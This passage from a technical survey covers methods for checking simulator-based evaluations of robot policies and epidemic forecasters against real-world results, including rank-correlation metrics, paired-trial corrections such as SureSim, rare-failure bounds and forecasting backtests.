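In importance sampling, the tester runs difficult cases more often than the simulator normally would, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. If the simulator usually draws situation s with probability p(s) and the tester draws it with probability q(s), the tester weights each failure by p(s)/q(s). Suppose the tester makes half of the 1,000 drawers low and stiff. About 250 attempts will fail, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, which gives an estimated rate of 250 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.05%. The tester also has 250 failures to study, but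 the method only works if the tester already knows roughly which situations cause failures.

An optimiser can search for difficult cases automatically. Khor and Weng trained a separate attacker for each of their 13 policies to make it perform badly by applying limited forces to the simulated robot's joints and body. Performance under attack predicted the policies' ranking on the real robot slightly less well than the ordinary test in the second simulator did. The attacks pushed the joints into movements quite unlike those of the real robot. Adversarial search can therefore find ways to make a policy fail without showing which policy will work best in normal use.

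As an alternative, they reweighted the ordinary simulated results towards the worst outcomes, with a limit on the total change. With the best of several limits, the resulting worst-case scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the real ranking, which is barely distinguishable from chance with only 13 policies. Their proof that such scores never rank policies less reliably assumes that the reweighting reduces variance, but for rare failures it can increase it. For example, raising a failure's probability from 1% to 10% raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.09.

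A failure found by search may also come from a fault in the simulator, as Feldt's aircraft results did. Engineers need to reproduce the failure on the real robot, or at least check that the conditions that caused it are physically possible, before they change the policy to avoid it.

Automated search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. It can try every height, weight and friction coefficient in the drawer simulator without ever producing a locked drawer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that simulators contain no signal of the failures that their omissions cause. Adversarial forces, mentioned earlier as a training method, can widen the search. A force that pulls back on the drawer might imitate a lock or a damper. But if engineers allow forces only on the robot's arm, as they might if they have never encountered a drawer that resists, the search will miss failures caused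 by such drawers.

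## Using real trials to correct simulated scores

Developers eventually have to run the policy in the real world to find the failures that a simulator cannot produce. Real trials are slow: in a navigation study described below, each took about six minutes, with a person watching. Developers learn more from each one if they run a paired trial, in which the same test case is run once in the world and once in the simulator. For the drawer robot, an engineer would measure a real drawer, rebuild it in the simulator, and have the robot open both from the same starting position.

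A team can use the pairs to check whether simulated and real scores rank policies in the same order. If they do, the team can choose between policies in the simulator. Predicting how often a policy will succeed takes more work, because the team has to estimate the simulator's error and correct for it.

### Measuring rank agreement

Suppose a team tests three policies in both places and gets these success rates:

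| Policy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²),

where Rᵢ and Sᵢ are policy i's real and simulated scores, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if the scores have no linear relationship. Here it is 0.0817/0.0953, or about 0.86.

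That looks good, but the simulator puts A and B in the wrong order. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a measure of such mistakes called the mean maximum rank violation. For each pair of policies, let V(i, j) be |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders them wrongly, and 0 otherwise. For K policies, the measure is

(1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

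For each policy, the metric finds the misordered pair with the largest real difference in performance, then averages these differences over all the policies. Here the simulator swaps A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.2, and ranks C correctly, so the violation is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real scores would add almost nothing to the violation, which is sensible because such differences are often noise.

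Neither number shows that the simulator understates average success by 0.15 (0.42 instead of 0.57), because adding the same amount to every simulated score would leave both unchanged.

The correlation also depends on which policies the team includes. Adding a barely trained policy that fails everywhere usually raises the correlation, even if the simulator cannot separate the good policies. With few policies, a high correlation can easily be due to chance. If real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give a correlation of 0.86 or more about one time in six.

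Pooling several tasks can be even more misleading. Suppose that in real trials policy A succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and 20% on a hard one, while policy B succeeds 80% and 10% of the time. If the simulator swaps the two policies' scores on both tasks, it ranks the worse policy first on each. Yet the correlation between real and simulated scores over the four pairs is 0.96, because both sets of scores are much higher on the easy task. Teams choosing between policies should therefore calculate the correlation separately for each task.

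### SIMPLER

Much of the recent work on robot arms builds on SIMPLER, a set of test scenes that Li, Hsu and colleagues made to copy two common laboratory setups. They placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and projected real textures onto them. They also adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until recorded commands moved it along the recorded path.

They then compared real and simulated success rates for six policies on three kinds of task: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. The correlation averaged 0.92 and the rank violation 0.056. A simpler method, which scores policies by how closely their actions match recorded demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.31 and a rank violation of 0.375. Three of the six policies were versions of the same network saved at different stages of training, including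 one from the beginning, which made the policies easier to rank.

The researchers also tried a version of domain randomisation for testing, averaging each policy's score over scenes with widely varied backgrounds, lighting and textures. The average correlation fell to 0.78. On the drawer tasks it was 0.49, compared with 0.94 for the scenes matched to reality. Random variation can make a policy more robust during training, but in a test it makes the images less like the real ones.

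Absolute errors remained large even when the simulated and real rankings agreed well. In a separate test with three policies on the drawer tasks, the best visual matching reduced the rank violation to 0.05, but simulated and real success rates still differed by an average of 14 percentage points. Li, Hsu and colleagues say that they aimed to estimate relative performance and do not want to replace real trials.

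The best evidence for SIMPLER is a prediction from simulation that the researchers later tested on a real robot arm. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded 29% of the time with one set of adjusted colours. Another policy was less sensitive to the arm's colours. When the researchers covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

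All of these policies had learned from real demonstrations, so none could have learned to exploit the simulator. The results therefore do not show that a simulator can rank policies trained in it.

### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested that harder case in an earlier study, *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They trained nine navigation models in a simulator called Habitat, where an agent uses its camera to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. They scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts and ran the models on the same routes in the real room and its simulated copy. They completed 405 runs in each, and the real runs took about 40 hours of robot time.

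The initial simulator settings were close to those of a public competition held in 2019. With these settings, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18.

The main cause was that simulated agents slid along walls when they hit them instead of stopping, a convenience copied from video games. The agents learned to steer into obstacles and slide around them, and the simulator measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line went through the wall. A real robot stops when its bumper touches something, so these policies failed badly outside the simulator.

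Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off for the tests and searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no movement error.

| | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation for path-weighted success | 0.60 | 0.88 |
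| Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average path-weighted success in simulation (0.57 in reality) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

(Path-weighted success gives less credit for a success that took a longer route than necessary.)

These correlations are imprecise because they come from only nine models. The usual 95% interval for the success-rate correlation runs from about −0.55 to 0.75 with the competition settings and from 0.41 to 0.97 with the best ones. The researchers also chose the settings using the same nine models, so the improved figures probably overstate somewhat how well the simulator predicts real performance. A fairer test would use new models in a different room. But the researchers had discovered the sliding problem before the search, and turning sliding off has a clear physical justification. Setting movement error to zero is harder to justify, since real robots do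 not move perfectly. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of that error was wrong.

Later navigation research adopted the change. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) turned sliding off so that agents could not exploit it.

### Scenes rebuilt from scans and video

SIMPLER's scenes took considerable manual work to build, and most of its objects were rigid. Newer systems reconstruct scenes from phone scans or video. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) scanned a robot's workspace and modelled soft objects as networks of masses and springs. They fitted the springs' stiffness to a video of a person handling each object. The robot had to pack a plush toy into a box, thread a rope through a clip, and push a T-shaped block into position.

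The correlations for the three tasks were between 0.90 and 0.94. A standard simulator gave correlations of 0.24 for the rope and 0.65 for the block, and could not simulate the toy stably. Both appearance and physics affected the correlations. Without colour correction, the correlation for the block fell from 0.92 to 0.53, and without detailed fitting of the springs, that for the toy fell from 0.94 to 0.69. Each real success rate came from only 16 to 27 trials, so many of the real differences between policies were also uncertain. For example, ten successes in 20 trials give a 95% interval from 27% to 73%.

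*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automated more of the process by turning one video into a simulated scene, which takes about five minutes per object. On seven tasks, the system had an average correlation of 0.91 and a rank violation of 0.018. In the paper's comparison, an earlier system, PolaRiS, had a correlation more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS does better if its users first fine-tune the policies briefly on its simulated images, which Ranawaka and colleagues did not do for either system.

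*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for teaching robots from videos of people. The researchers found a correlation of 0.89 between simulated and real results, with a rank violation of 0.06, but they trained one policy for the simulator and a separate one for the real robot. Their result supports using the simulator to choose a training method, but it is little evidence of how a particular trained policy will perform. They also pooled four tasks of very different difficulty, which may have raised the correlation.

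*SimFoundry* also includes results for an existing policy before and after fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations of 13 tasks. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 30% to 61% in simulation and from 28% to 46% in real trials, so the gap between the two widened from 2 points to 15. On seven tasks left out of the fine-tuning, the gap narrowed from 11 points to 7. A correction measured on one policy may therefore be wrong for its next version, especially on the tasks used for fine-tuning.

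### Learned video simulators

Some developers replace the physics engine with a video model. The model receives a camera image and the robot's next commands, and generates the frames that should follow. The policy responds to those frames with new commands, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Developers don't have to write equations for cloth or flesh, but the model's physics is only as good as its training videos. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test bed of this kind at Google.

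In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on recordings of a surgical robot. They tested three policies, each at two stages of training, on four suturing tasks with a practice pad. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.72, but the simulated rates were 14 percentage points too high on average. In some generated videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that was not lined up with it.

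Their first version had learned only from recordings of successful attempts. The researchers compared it with a version that had also seen failures:

| Training videos | Average correlation | Rank violation | Overstatement of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and failures | 0.71 | 0.13 | 14 points |
| Successes only | 0.62 | 0.15 | 33 points |

Leaving out the failures barely changed the rank violation but more than doubled the overstatement, so a team that checked only the ranking would have missed most of the added error. Zbinden and colleagues also tested the policy on three steps of gallbladder removal in pig tissue, where it succeeded in 8 of 9 simulated attempts and 7 of 9 real ones. Nine attempts are too few to tell whether the overstatement was smaller there.

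### Estimating the real success rate

Paired trials can also correct an overstatement of this kind. Let Y be a policy's real score on a test case, and let F be its simulated score on the same case. Averaged over the conditions in which people will use the policy, the earlier identity R = S + (R − S) becomes

E[Y] = E[F] + E[Y − F].

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the two terms on the right from different data, in a method called SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few measured results with many machine predictions. With n paired trials and N additional simulated ones, the basic estimate is

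μ̂ = (mean of F in the N additional trials) + (mean of Y − F in the n pairs).

The procedure is:

1. Draw n + N test cases at random from the conditions of use.
2. Rebuild every case in the simulator and run the policy on it.
3. Choose n of the cases at random, and run the policy on them in the world.
4. Average the real-minus-simulated differences, and add the result to the average of the other simulated scores.

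The estimate is unbiased no matter how wrong the simulator is, because the paired differences include all of its errors. These include errors that the policy learned to exploit, so the method also works for policies trained in the same simulator.

Suppose a drawer robot averages 0.70 in 60 real trials and 0.82 in the matching simulated ones, and then 0.80 in 700 more simulated trials. The simulator overstates the robot's success by 0.12 on the pairs, so the estimate is

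0.80 + (0.70 − 0.82) = 0.68.

It is slightly below the real average of 0.70 because the 60 paired drawers were a little easier than average for the simulated robot.

The advantage over using the real trials alone is precision. Let σ_Y and σ_F be the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and let ρ be the correlation between them across the pairs. This correlation compares test cases for one policy, unlike r, which compares policies. The variance of the estimate is

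(σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F)/n + σ_F²/N.

If both standard deviations are 0.35 and ρ is 0.72, the variance is 0.0686/60 + 0.1225/700 = 0.00132, and the standard error is 0.036. The 60 real trials alone would give a standard error of 0.35/√60 = 0.045. To reach 0.036 without a simulator, the team would need about 93 real trials.

### How much correlation is enough?

Subtracting a simulated score from a real one removes the variation they share but adds the simulated score's own variation. If both scores have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, then with n pairs and unlimited additional simulations, the variance of the estimate is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, compared with σ²/n for the real trials alone. The simulator therefore reduces the variance only if ρ is above 0.5. With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulations, the threshold is 0.54.

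A weight λ on the simulated scores removes this threshold:

μ̂ = (mean of Y in the pairs) + λ × (mean of F in the additional trials − mean of F in the pairs).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic estimate and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. The variance is smallest when

λ = ρ(σ_Y/σ_F) / (1 + n/N),

and it is then (σ_Y²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(n + N)). For the drawer robot, the best weight is 0.66, which gives an estimate of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.033. The standard errors for other correlations, with everything else unchanged, are:

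| Correlation across pairs | Real trials alone | Unweighted | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| 0.72 | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

A useless simulator makes the unweighted estimate much worse. The best weight in that case is zero, which removes the simulator's scores from the estimate. But nobody knows the best weight in advance, and estimating it from a small number of pairs causes a problem discussed below.

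### SureSim on a real robot

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with two policies for a robot arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the additional simulations, they used up to 2,100 objects from existing libraries. One policy had been trained on 200 demonstrations with a tomato, so the other objects were new to it. The other policy was π₀, a general-purpose policy that they had fine-tuned on seven objects.

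They took two steps to raise the correlation without adding real trials. They used the same random seed in simulation and in the real trials, since some policies choose their actions partly at random. They also averaged each simulated score over 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square, because a real object is never exactly where its simulated copy is.

| Policy and test | Correlation | Average real score | Real trials saved |
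|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.25 | More than 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | More than 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | None |

Each test used 60 pairs. To calculate the savings, the researchers counted how many real trials it would take to get an equally narrow interval without the simulator.

The third test shows that the correlation depends on the test cases as well as the simulator. It used the same simulator, robot and policy as the second test but left out the hardest starting position. π₀ then almost always succeeded, so the real scores hardly varied and there was little for the simulator to predict. The paired differences had about twice the variance of the real scores. A team can compare these two variances in its own pairs before running thousands of simulations.

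The savings are smaller than the formulas above suggest. For the tomato policy, SureSim cut the width of the 90% interval by 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16, whereas a normal approximation with the reported variances predicts a cut of about 25%. SureSim uses a more conservative interval, which is valid for any number of trials as long as the scores have known limits, such as 0 and 1.

That interval is based on a betting game. For each possible value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler bets that the results will be higher or lower than m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by ten. The 90% interval contains every value of m for which the gambler's money stayed below ten times the starting amount.

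All of this assumes the additional simulated cases come from the same distribution as the pairs. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large library of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so they had to treat their own objects and the library objects as samples from one population. In the second test, π₀'s simulated score averaged 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. If the library objects were harder than those the robot will handle in use, the estimate would be about 0.05 too low, and the interval would not reflect this error.

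### Why more simulation stops helping

As the number of additional simulations N grows, σ_F²/N shrinks toward zero, but the variance of the paired differences divided by n stays the same. In the drawer example, the standard error is 0.036 with 700 additional simulations and would be 0.034 with infinitely many. To halve the 0.034, the team would have to run four times as many pairs or build a simulator that predicts individual trials better.

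Badithela and colleagues saw the same limit in practice. They reused their library objects to run up to 50,000 additional simulations, and SureSim's intervals stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. They consider this desirable, because intervals that kept shrinking would become narrower than the real trials could justify.

Estimating the weight λ from the data can produce this kind of false confidence. Statisticians call a simulated score weighted this way a control variate. *Sim2Val* (2025) applies the technique to tests on different platforms. It also trains a function to predict the real result from simulated measurements and features of the scenario, which can greatly raise the correlation. Training this function on data from outside the pairs leaves all the pairs available for the correction.

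Researchers often use the same pairs to estimate both the weight and the remaining error, which can make the calculated variance too low. With only two pairs, a fitted line passes through both points exactly, so the remaining error appears to be zero. With more pairs, the effect is weaker but can still be present.

Badithela and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 100 pairs, for which they knew the true average. At the lower confidence levels they tried, the control-variate intervals contained the true average less often than they should have, and the problem got worse as the number of simulations grew. At 99% confidence, the intervals were valid and narrower than SureSim's. They point out that someone with real data cannot tell which case applies.

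A team could estimate the weight from earlier trials or from pairs set aside. Setting pairs aside leaves fewer for the correction, and Badithela and colleagues warn that even an unbiased variance estimate can be too low in a particular sample. A fixed weight with an interval designed for small samples is safer, even if the interval is wider.

### Rare failures

Average success rates say little about failures that occur once in hundreds of attempts. The earlier calculation, in which 299 clean trials supported a limit of 1%, works for any number of trials n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is the value that gives a clean run a probability of 0.05:

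(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent real trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. This approximation is often called the rule of three.

| Real trials without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Robot time at six minutes a trial |
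|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% | 2 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3,000 hours |

A robot that succeeds in all of 20 trials, a common number in research papers, might still fail one time in eight. If it fails and the engineers fix the cause, they have a new policy and must restart the count.

Combining real trials with simulation does not remove this limit. Suppose the drawer robot completes 300 paired trials without failing in reality or in simulation, and then fails in 0.02% of 100,000 additional simulated trials. Every paired difference is zero, so the correction and its estimated standard error are both zero. The combined estimate would be a failure rate of 0.02% with almost no uncertainty.

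But if one real drawer in 200 is locked and the simulator has no locks, there is a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) that none of the 300 real drawers is locked. In that case, the true failure rate is about 25 times the estimate. The 300 pairs do show, with 95% confidence, that the robot succeeds in the simulator but fails in the real world in at most 1% of cases. So the upper limit on the real failure rate is the simulated rate plus one percentage point. To lower that limit, the team needs more real trials or a reason to believe that the simulator has left nothing out.

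The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions of use. Suppose the team runs its 300 trials by opening ten drawers 30 times each, and in the buildings where the robot will work, one drawer in 20 has a damper that keeps the robot from opening it. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten test drawers has such a damper, in which case the team would see 300 successes from a robot that fails 5% of the time. For any failure that depends on the drawer, the team has run only ten trials and can conclude at most that the robot would fail on fewer than about 26% of drawers.

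## Testing on real records the system has never seen

Developers of epidemic forecasters cannot run paired trials, because nobody can stage a real outbreak to match a simulated one. Instead, they can run a backtest, which replays past records, gives the system only the data available at each date, and compares its forecasts with what happened next. Backtests are cheap and can cover decades of records, but their designers already know how every outbreak ended.

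### Rules for a backtest

A common mistake is to test a system on today's version of the data. Health agencies revise their counts as late reports arrive. Suppose a state has 100 deaths every week, and its agency receives 60% of the reports within one week, 85% within two and all of them within three. The final record for the last three weeks is 100, 100, 100. But a forecaster working at the time would have had 100, 85, 60, which looks like an epidemic in steep decline. A backtest on the final record removes this difficulty and makes the forecaster look more accurate than it would have been at the time. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) avoids the mistake by using archived snapshots of US measles counts to compare each day's betting prices with the counts published by that day.

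A backtest also needs a naive baseline, usually one that repeats the last observed value for every future week, with prediction intervals based on the size of past changes. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) report in *Leveraging Synthetic and Genetic Data to Improve Epidemic Forecasting* that only 7 of 22 models that forecast US COVID-19 cases in real time beat this baseline.

Agencies deciding whether to adopt a forecaster also need to know how it compares with the expert forecasts they already have. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects forecasts from many teams and combines them into an ensemble, which usually beats its individual members. A new forecaster that loses to the ensemble might still improve it by making different errors. Dudley and Magdaleno tested this for betting markets on influenza by mixing the two forecasts,

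q = w × p_ensemble + (1 − w) × p_market,

and looking for the weight w that gave the best score. Over 16 weekly markets in early 2026, two of their three scores were best with no weight on the market. The third improved only from 1.885 to 1.873.

Developers should report both error and interval coverage, as in the earlier tests inside the simulator. They should also record what the simulator's builders knew about the test period, because that knowledge can influence the training data even if the records do not.

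### The weighted interval score

Mean absolute error judges only the central forecast, but a hospital planning its beds also needs to know how bad things could get. The weighted interval score (WIS) judges the whole forecast. Let m be the forecast's median, y the outcome, and [l, u] the interval that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. The score for that interval is

IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

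where the distance is zero if y is inside. A forecast with K intervals then receives

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) × IS_αₖ] / (K + ½).

A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better. The score rises when intervals are wider or miss the outcome. If a team gives only a median, every interval has zero width and the WIS equals the absolute error.

Suppose three forecasts of weekly deaths all have a median of 100. One narrow forecast has a 50% interval of 90 to 110 and a 95% interval of 70 to 130. A wider one has a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 40 to 160.

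| Outcome | Median only | Narrow intervals | Wide intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 deaths | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| 140 deaths | 40.0 | 26.6 | 21.2 |

A narrow forecast scores better than a wide one in an ordinary week but worse in a bad week. Over many weeks, a team gets the best expected score by reporting how uncertain it actually is.

Forecasting hubs commonly calculate the weighted interval score (WIS) from 11 intervals and the median, which together require 23 quantiles. Researchers often divide a model's WIS by the baseline's to get a relative WIS, which is below 1 if the model beats the baseline. They still need to report coverage, because a forecast with accurate medians can score well even if its intervals are poor. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* includes a synthetic outbreak in which a neural network's WIS was about an eighth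 of the baseline's, although its 90% intervals contained only 32% of the outcomes.

### Mantis

Mantis, the disease forecaster introduced earlier, is the most ambitious test so far of training only on simulated outbreaks. Dudley and colleagues trained it on more than 400 million simulated days of diseases that spread from person to person, through mosquitoes or other vectors, or through a contaminated environment. A user supplies up to 112 weeks of counts, the population, and the type of transmission, and can add a related series such as hospital admissions. Mantis returns 23 quantiles for each future week without retraining.

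In the main backtest, Mantis forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico from April 2020 to November 2021. Dudley and colleagues gave it the data available on each date, as far as they could, and compared its forecasts with those that teams had submitted to the CDC's hub at the time. Those teams could refit their models every week and correct strange results by hand. The table shows the results from the January 2026 version of the Mantis paper.

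| | Mantis | CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Relative mean absolute error | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Relative WIS | 0.63 | 0.61 |

This is close to a tie, which is impressive for a network that had never trained on a real outbreak. Its 95% intervals had 91% coverage, so they missed almost twice as often as they should have.

The backtest contains about 23,000 forecasts, but they are far from independent. Neighbouring states had waves at similar times, and forecasts made in successive weeks overlap. All of the forecasts are also for COVID-19, so together they amount to a single trial of how Mantis handles a new disease.

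Dudley and colleagues therefore also tested Mantis on influenza-like illness, dengue, scarlet fever, smallpox and hepatitis B. It consistently ranked in the top two, though its 95% intervals for smallpox covered only 87% of the outcomes. Even if the six diseases were a random sample and Mantis had done well on all of them, it could still fail on up to 39% of diseases, at 95% confidence. The historical tests also favour places with good records, because the team dropped any series with at least 10% of its data missing, which excluded most states.

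An unrealistic detail in a simulator can hurt a system's performance on real records. Mantis did unusually badly on COVID-19 in Vermont, where recorded hospital admissions lagged behind deaths. Dudley and colleagues suspect a reporting problem. In their simulator, people who die have always been admitted first, so Mantis's training data would have included few records like Vermont's.

### Hepatitis B and dengue

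Hepatitis B tests Mantis on a type of disease absent from its training. It spreads through blood and can become chronic, whereas the simulated diseases were mostly short infections that spread in other ways. Dudley and colleagues take the good result as a sign that Mantis learned how contagion works in general, but they consider the evidence limited because they do not know how far this ability extends.

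Another, simpler explanation is that forecasting a slowly changing disease eight weeks ahead may require little more than smoothing out noise and continuing the trend. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes a general-purpose forecaster that used only past case counts and was competitive at short range with an ensemble of European disease models. Short-range accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything specific to epidemics. Forecasting turning points would be a better test, because continuing the trend gives the wrong answer there.

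Mantis forecast one dengue surge 18 weeks ahead. That much warning would be valuable, but a single success doesn't show how often Mantis predicts surges that never happen. A fair test would count every surge it forecast that far ahead and every surge it missed.

### What made the difference?

Dudley and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. In the first, they trained a network with about 200 times fewer parameters on the same simulated data. Its error on COVID-19 deaths was 89% higher than the original system's. In the second, they trained the full network only on real COVID-19 data, adding new data as the pandemic went on. Its error was 262% higher than the original system's.

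The second result is weaker evidence for simulation than it sounds, because the network trained on real data was a very weak alternative. If these percentages apply to the same forecasts as the relative error of 0.65, that network had a relative error of about 2.4, more than twice the error of repeating last week's deaths. It had 150 million parameters and far too little COVID-19 data to learn from, and nobody would have used it.

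Osthus and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory made a fairer comparison. They trained one network on about 2,000 real records of influenza, tuberculosis and other respiratory diseases, and others on simulated outbreaks. The networks trained on simulations generally forecast COVID-19 cases better, even with equal amounts of training data. Networks trained on both kinds of data did best.

To find out why simulated training helped, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the real records of older respiratory diseases from the simulated ones, then gave it COVID-19 data. It labelled more than 90% of the COVID-19 examples as simulated. The COVID-19 data apparently resembled the simulations more than the older records, which may explain the benefit.

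### What the simulator's builders knew

The people who designed Mantis's simulator already knew roughly how COVID-19 behaves. The simulator's ranges for the delay between infection and infectiousness and for how fast immunity fades come from COVID-19 studies that did not exist in April 2020, when the backtest begins.

The structure of the simulator may matter more than these ranges. In the simulator, outbreaks can have several waves, the share of cases reported can rise as testing expands, and governments can reduce contacts once cases pass a threshold. All three happened with COVID-19. An epidemiologist could have thought of them in 2019, but might not have made them so common in the training data.

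Other details suggest that the builders did not simply copy the COVID-19 pandemic. At the listed base rates, one case in the person-to-person simulator infects at most about 2.4 others before seasonal and super-spreading effects, which is lower than many early estimates for COVID-19. The same network also did well on older diseases, though the builders could have known about those too.

Dudley and colleagues could measure the effect of hindsight by removing the features inspired by COVID-19, retraining the network and repeating the backtest. Training takes only about two days on one graphics processor. They should also list any design choices they made by looking at the test records. For instance, they kept a simplified daily time step because it improved performance. If they measured that improvement on real outbreaks, those outbreaks were no longer fully unseen.

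Osthus and colleagues tried to limit hindsight by using only training data that could have existed before 2020. They set their simulator's default values to match a common strain of influenza, then widened the ranges using measles, dengue, Zika and other viruses. Two of their networks trained only on simulations had a better WIS than the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble, whose relative WIS was 0.81 between July 2020 and December 2021. The 95% intervals from all eight of the study's models covered between 84% and 88% of the outcomes, closer to the intended 95% than the ensemble's 80%.

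This is the best evidence that simulated training could have helped without knowledge of COVID-19, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The networks received case counts as they stood in September 2023, while the CDC's teams had worked with unrevised counts, so Osthus and colleagues call their results a best case in this respect. Hindsight could also have influenced the choice of simulator, which models new variants replacing old ones, because the importance of variants was well known by 2026. One of the two winning networks used variant data that would have arrived too late for real-time forecasts, but a health agency could have run the other at the time because it used only total cases.

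### Forecasts made in advance

In a prospective test, developers submit each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't adjust it to fit the result or leave out weeks when they forecast poorly. The CDC has run such a test for influenza since the 2013/14 season, as Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. A team could freeze its network before flu season, submit a forecast every week and publish all the scores.

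Dudley and colleagues announced live use of Mantis in the 2025–26 season, but their January 2026 paper gives no scores from it. In their August 2026 paper on Reservoir, they wrote that public health agencies in multiple countries were using Mantis, but did not name the agencies or report how accurate the forecasts had been. Two of Mantis's authors also wrote the betting-market study, which compares markets with the CDC's influenza forecasts for the same season but does not score Mantis. Agencies may use a forecaster because they find it convenient or promising, so scored forecasts are needed to show that it is accurate.

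Good scores for influenza, which returns every year and has long records, would not show how well Mantis can forecast a new disease from a few weeks of data, which is its main attraction. To test that, developers would also need to file forecasts for small or unfamiliar outbreaks as they begin. Pandemics are too rare to provide many tests, so evidence about them will probably have to combine live forecasts of smaller outbreaks with careful backtests.

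### When simulated skill carries over

A study from outside epidemiology gives encouraging evidence. When a retailer introduces a new policy for ordering stock, it has no records of how much stock arrives under that policy. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) simulated new ordering policies, trained forecasting networks on the results, and compared the networks' forecasts with what happened when a major retailer adopted the policies. They also trained the same kind of network on real data from earlier policies.

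| Average error two weeks ahead | Trained on simulations | Trained on older real data |
|---|---|---|
| First policy, about 20,000 products | 11.7% ± 2.8 | 14.8% ± 3.1 |
| Second policy, about 100,000 products | 15.3% ± 7.4 | 27.8% ± 6.3 |

The simulator-trained network had the lower error at every reported range. Its advantage was small and uncertain for the first policy but large for the second, perhaps because the second differed more from earlier practice. The networks' errors on held-out simulated data were between 9.1% and 11.9%, so moving to real-world data reduced their accuracy relatively little.

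The simulator was not very accurate for individual products, where its order quantities explained only 24% of the variation in the real ones. The forecasters predicted total deliveries, so errors on individual products may have partly cancelled out. The simulator's task was also easier than an epidemic simulator's, because it replayed real records of demand, prices and delivery times and calculated only how orders and stock would respond. An epidemic simulator also has to predict how people will behave.

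### When it doesn't

*A systematic comparison* gives an example of a model that performed well in simulation but not on real data. Its mechanistic model beat a neural network on synthetic outbreaks but lost to it on London's first COVID-19 wave.

| | Synthetic outbreak, R0 = 1.5 | Synthetic outbreak, R0 = 2 | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative WIS, mechanistic model | 0.19 | 0.09 | 3.88 |
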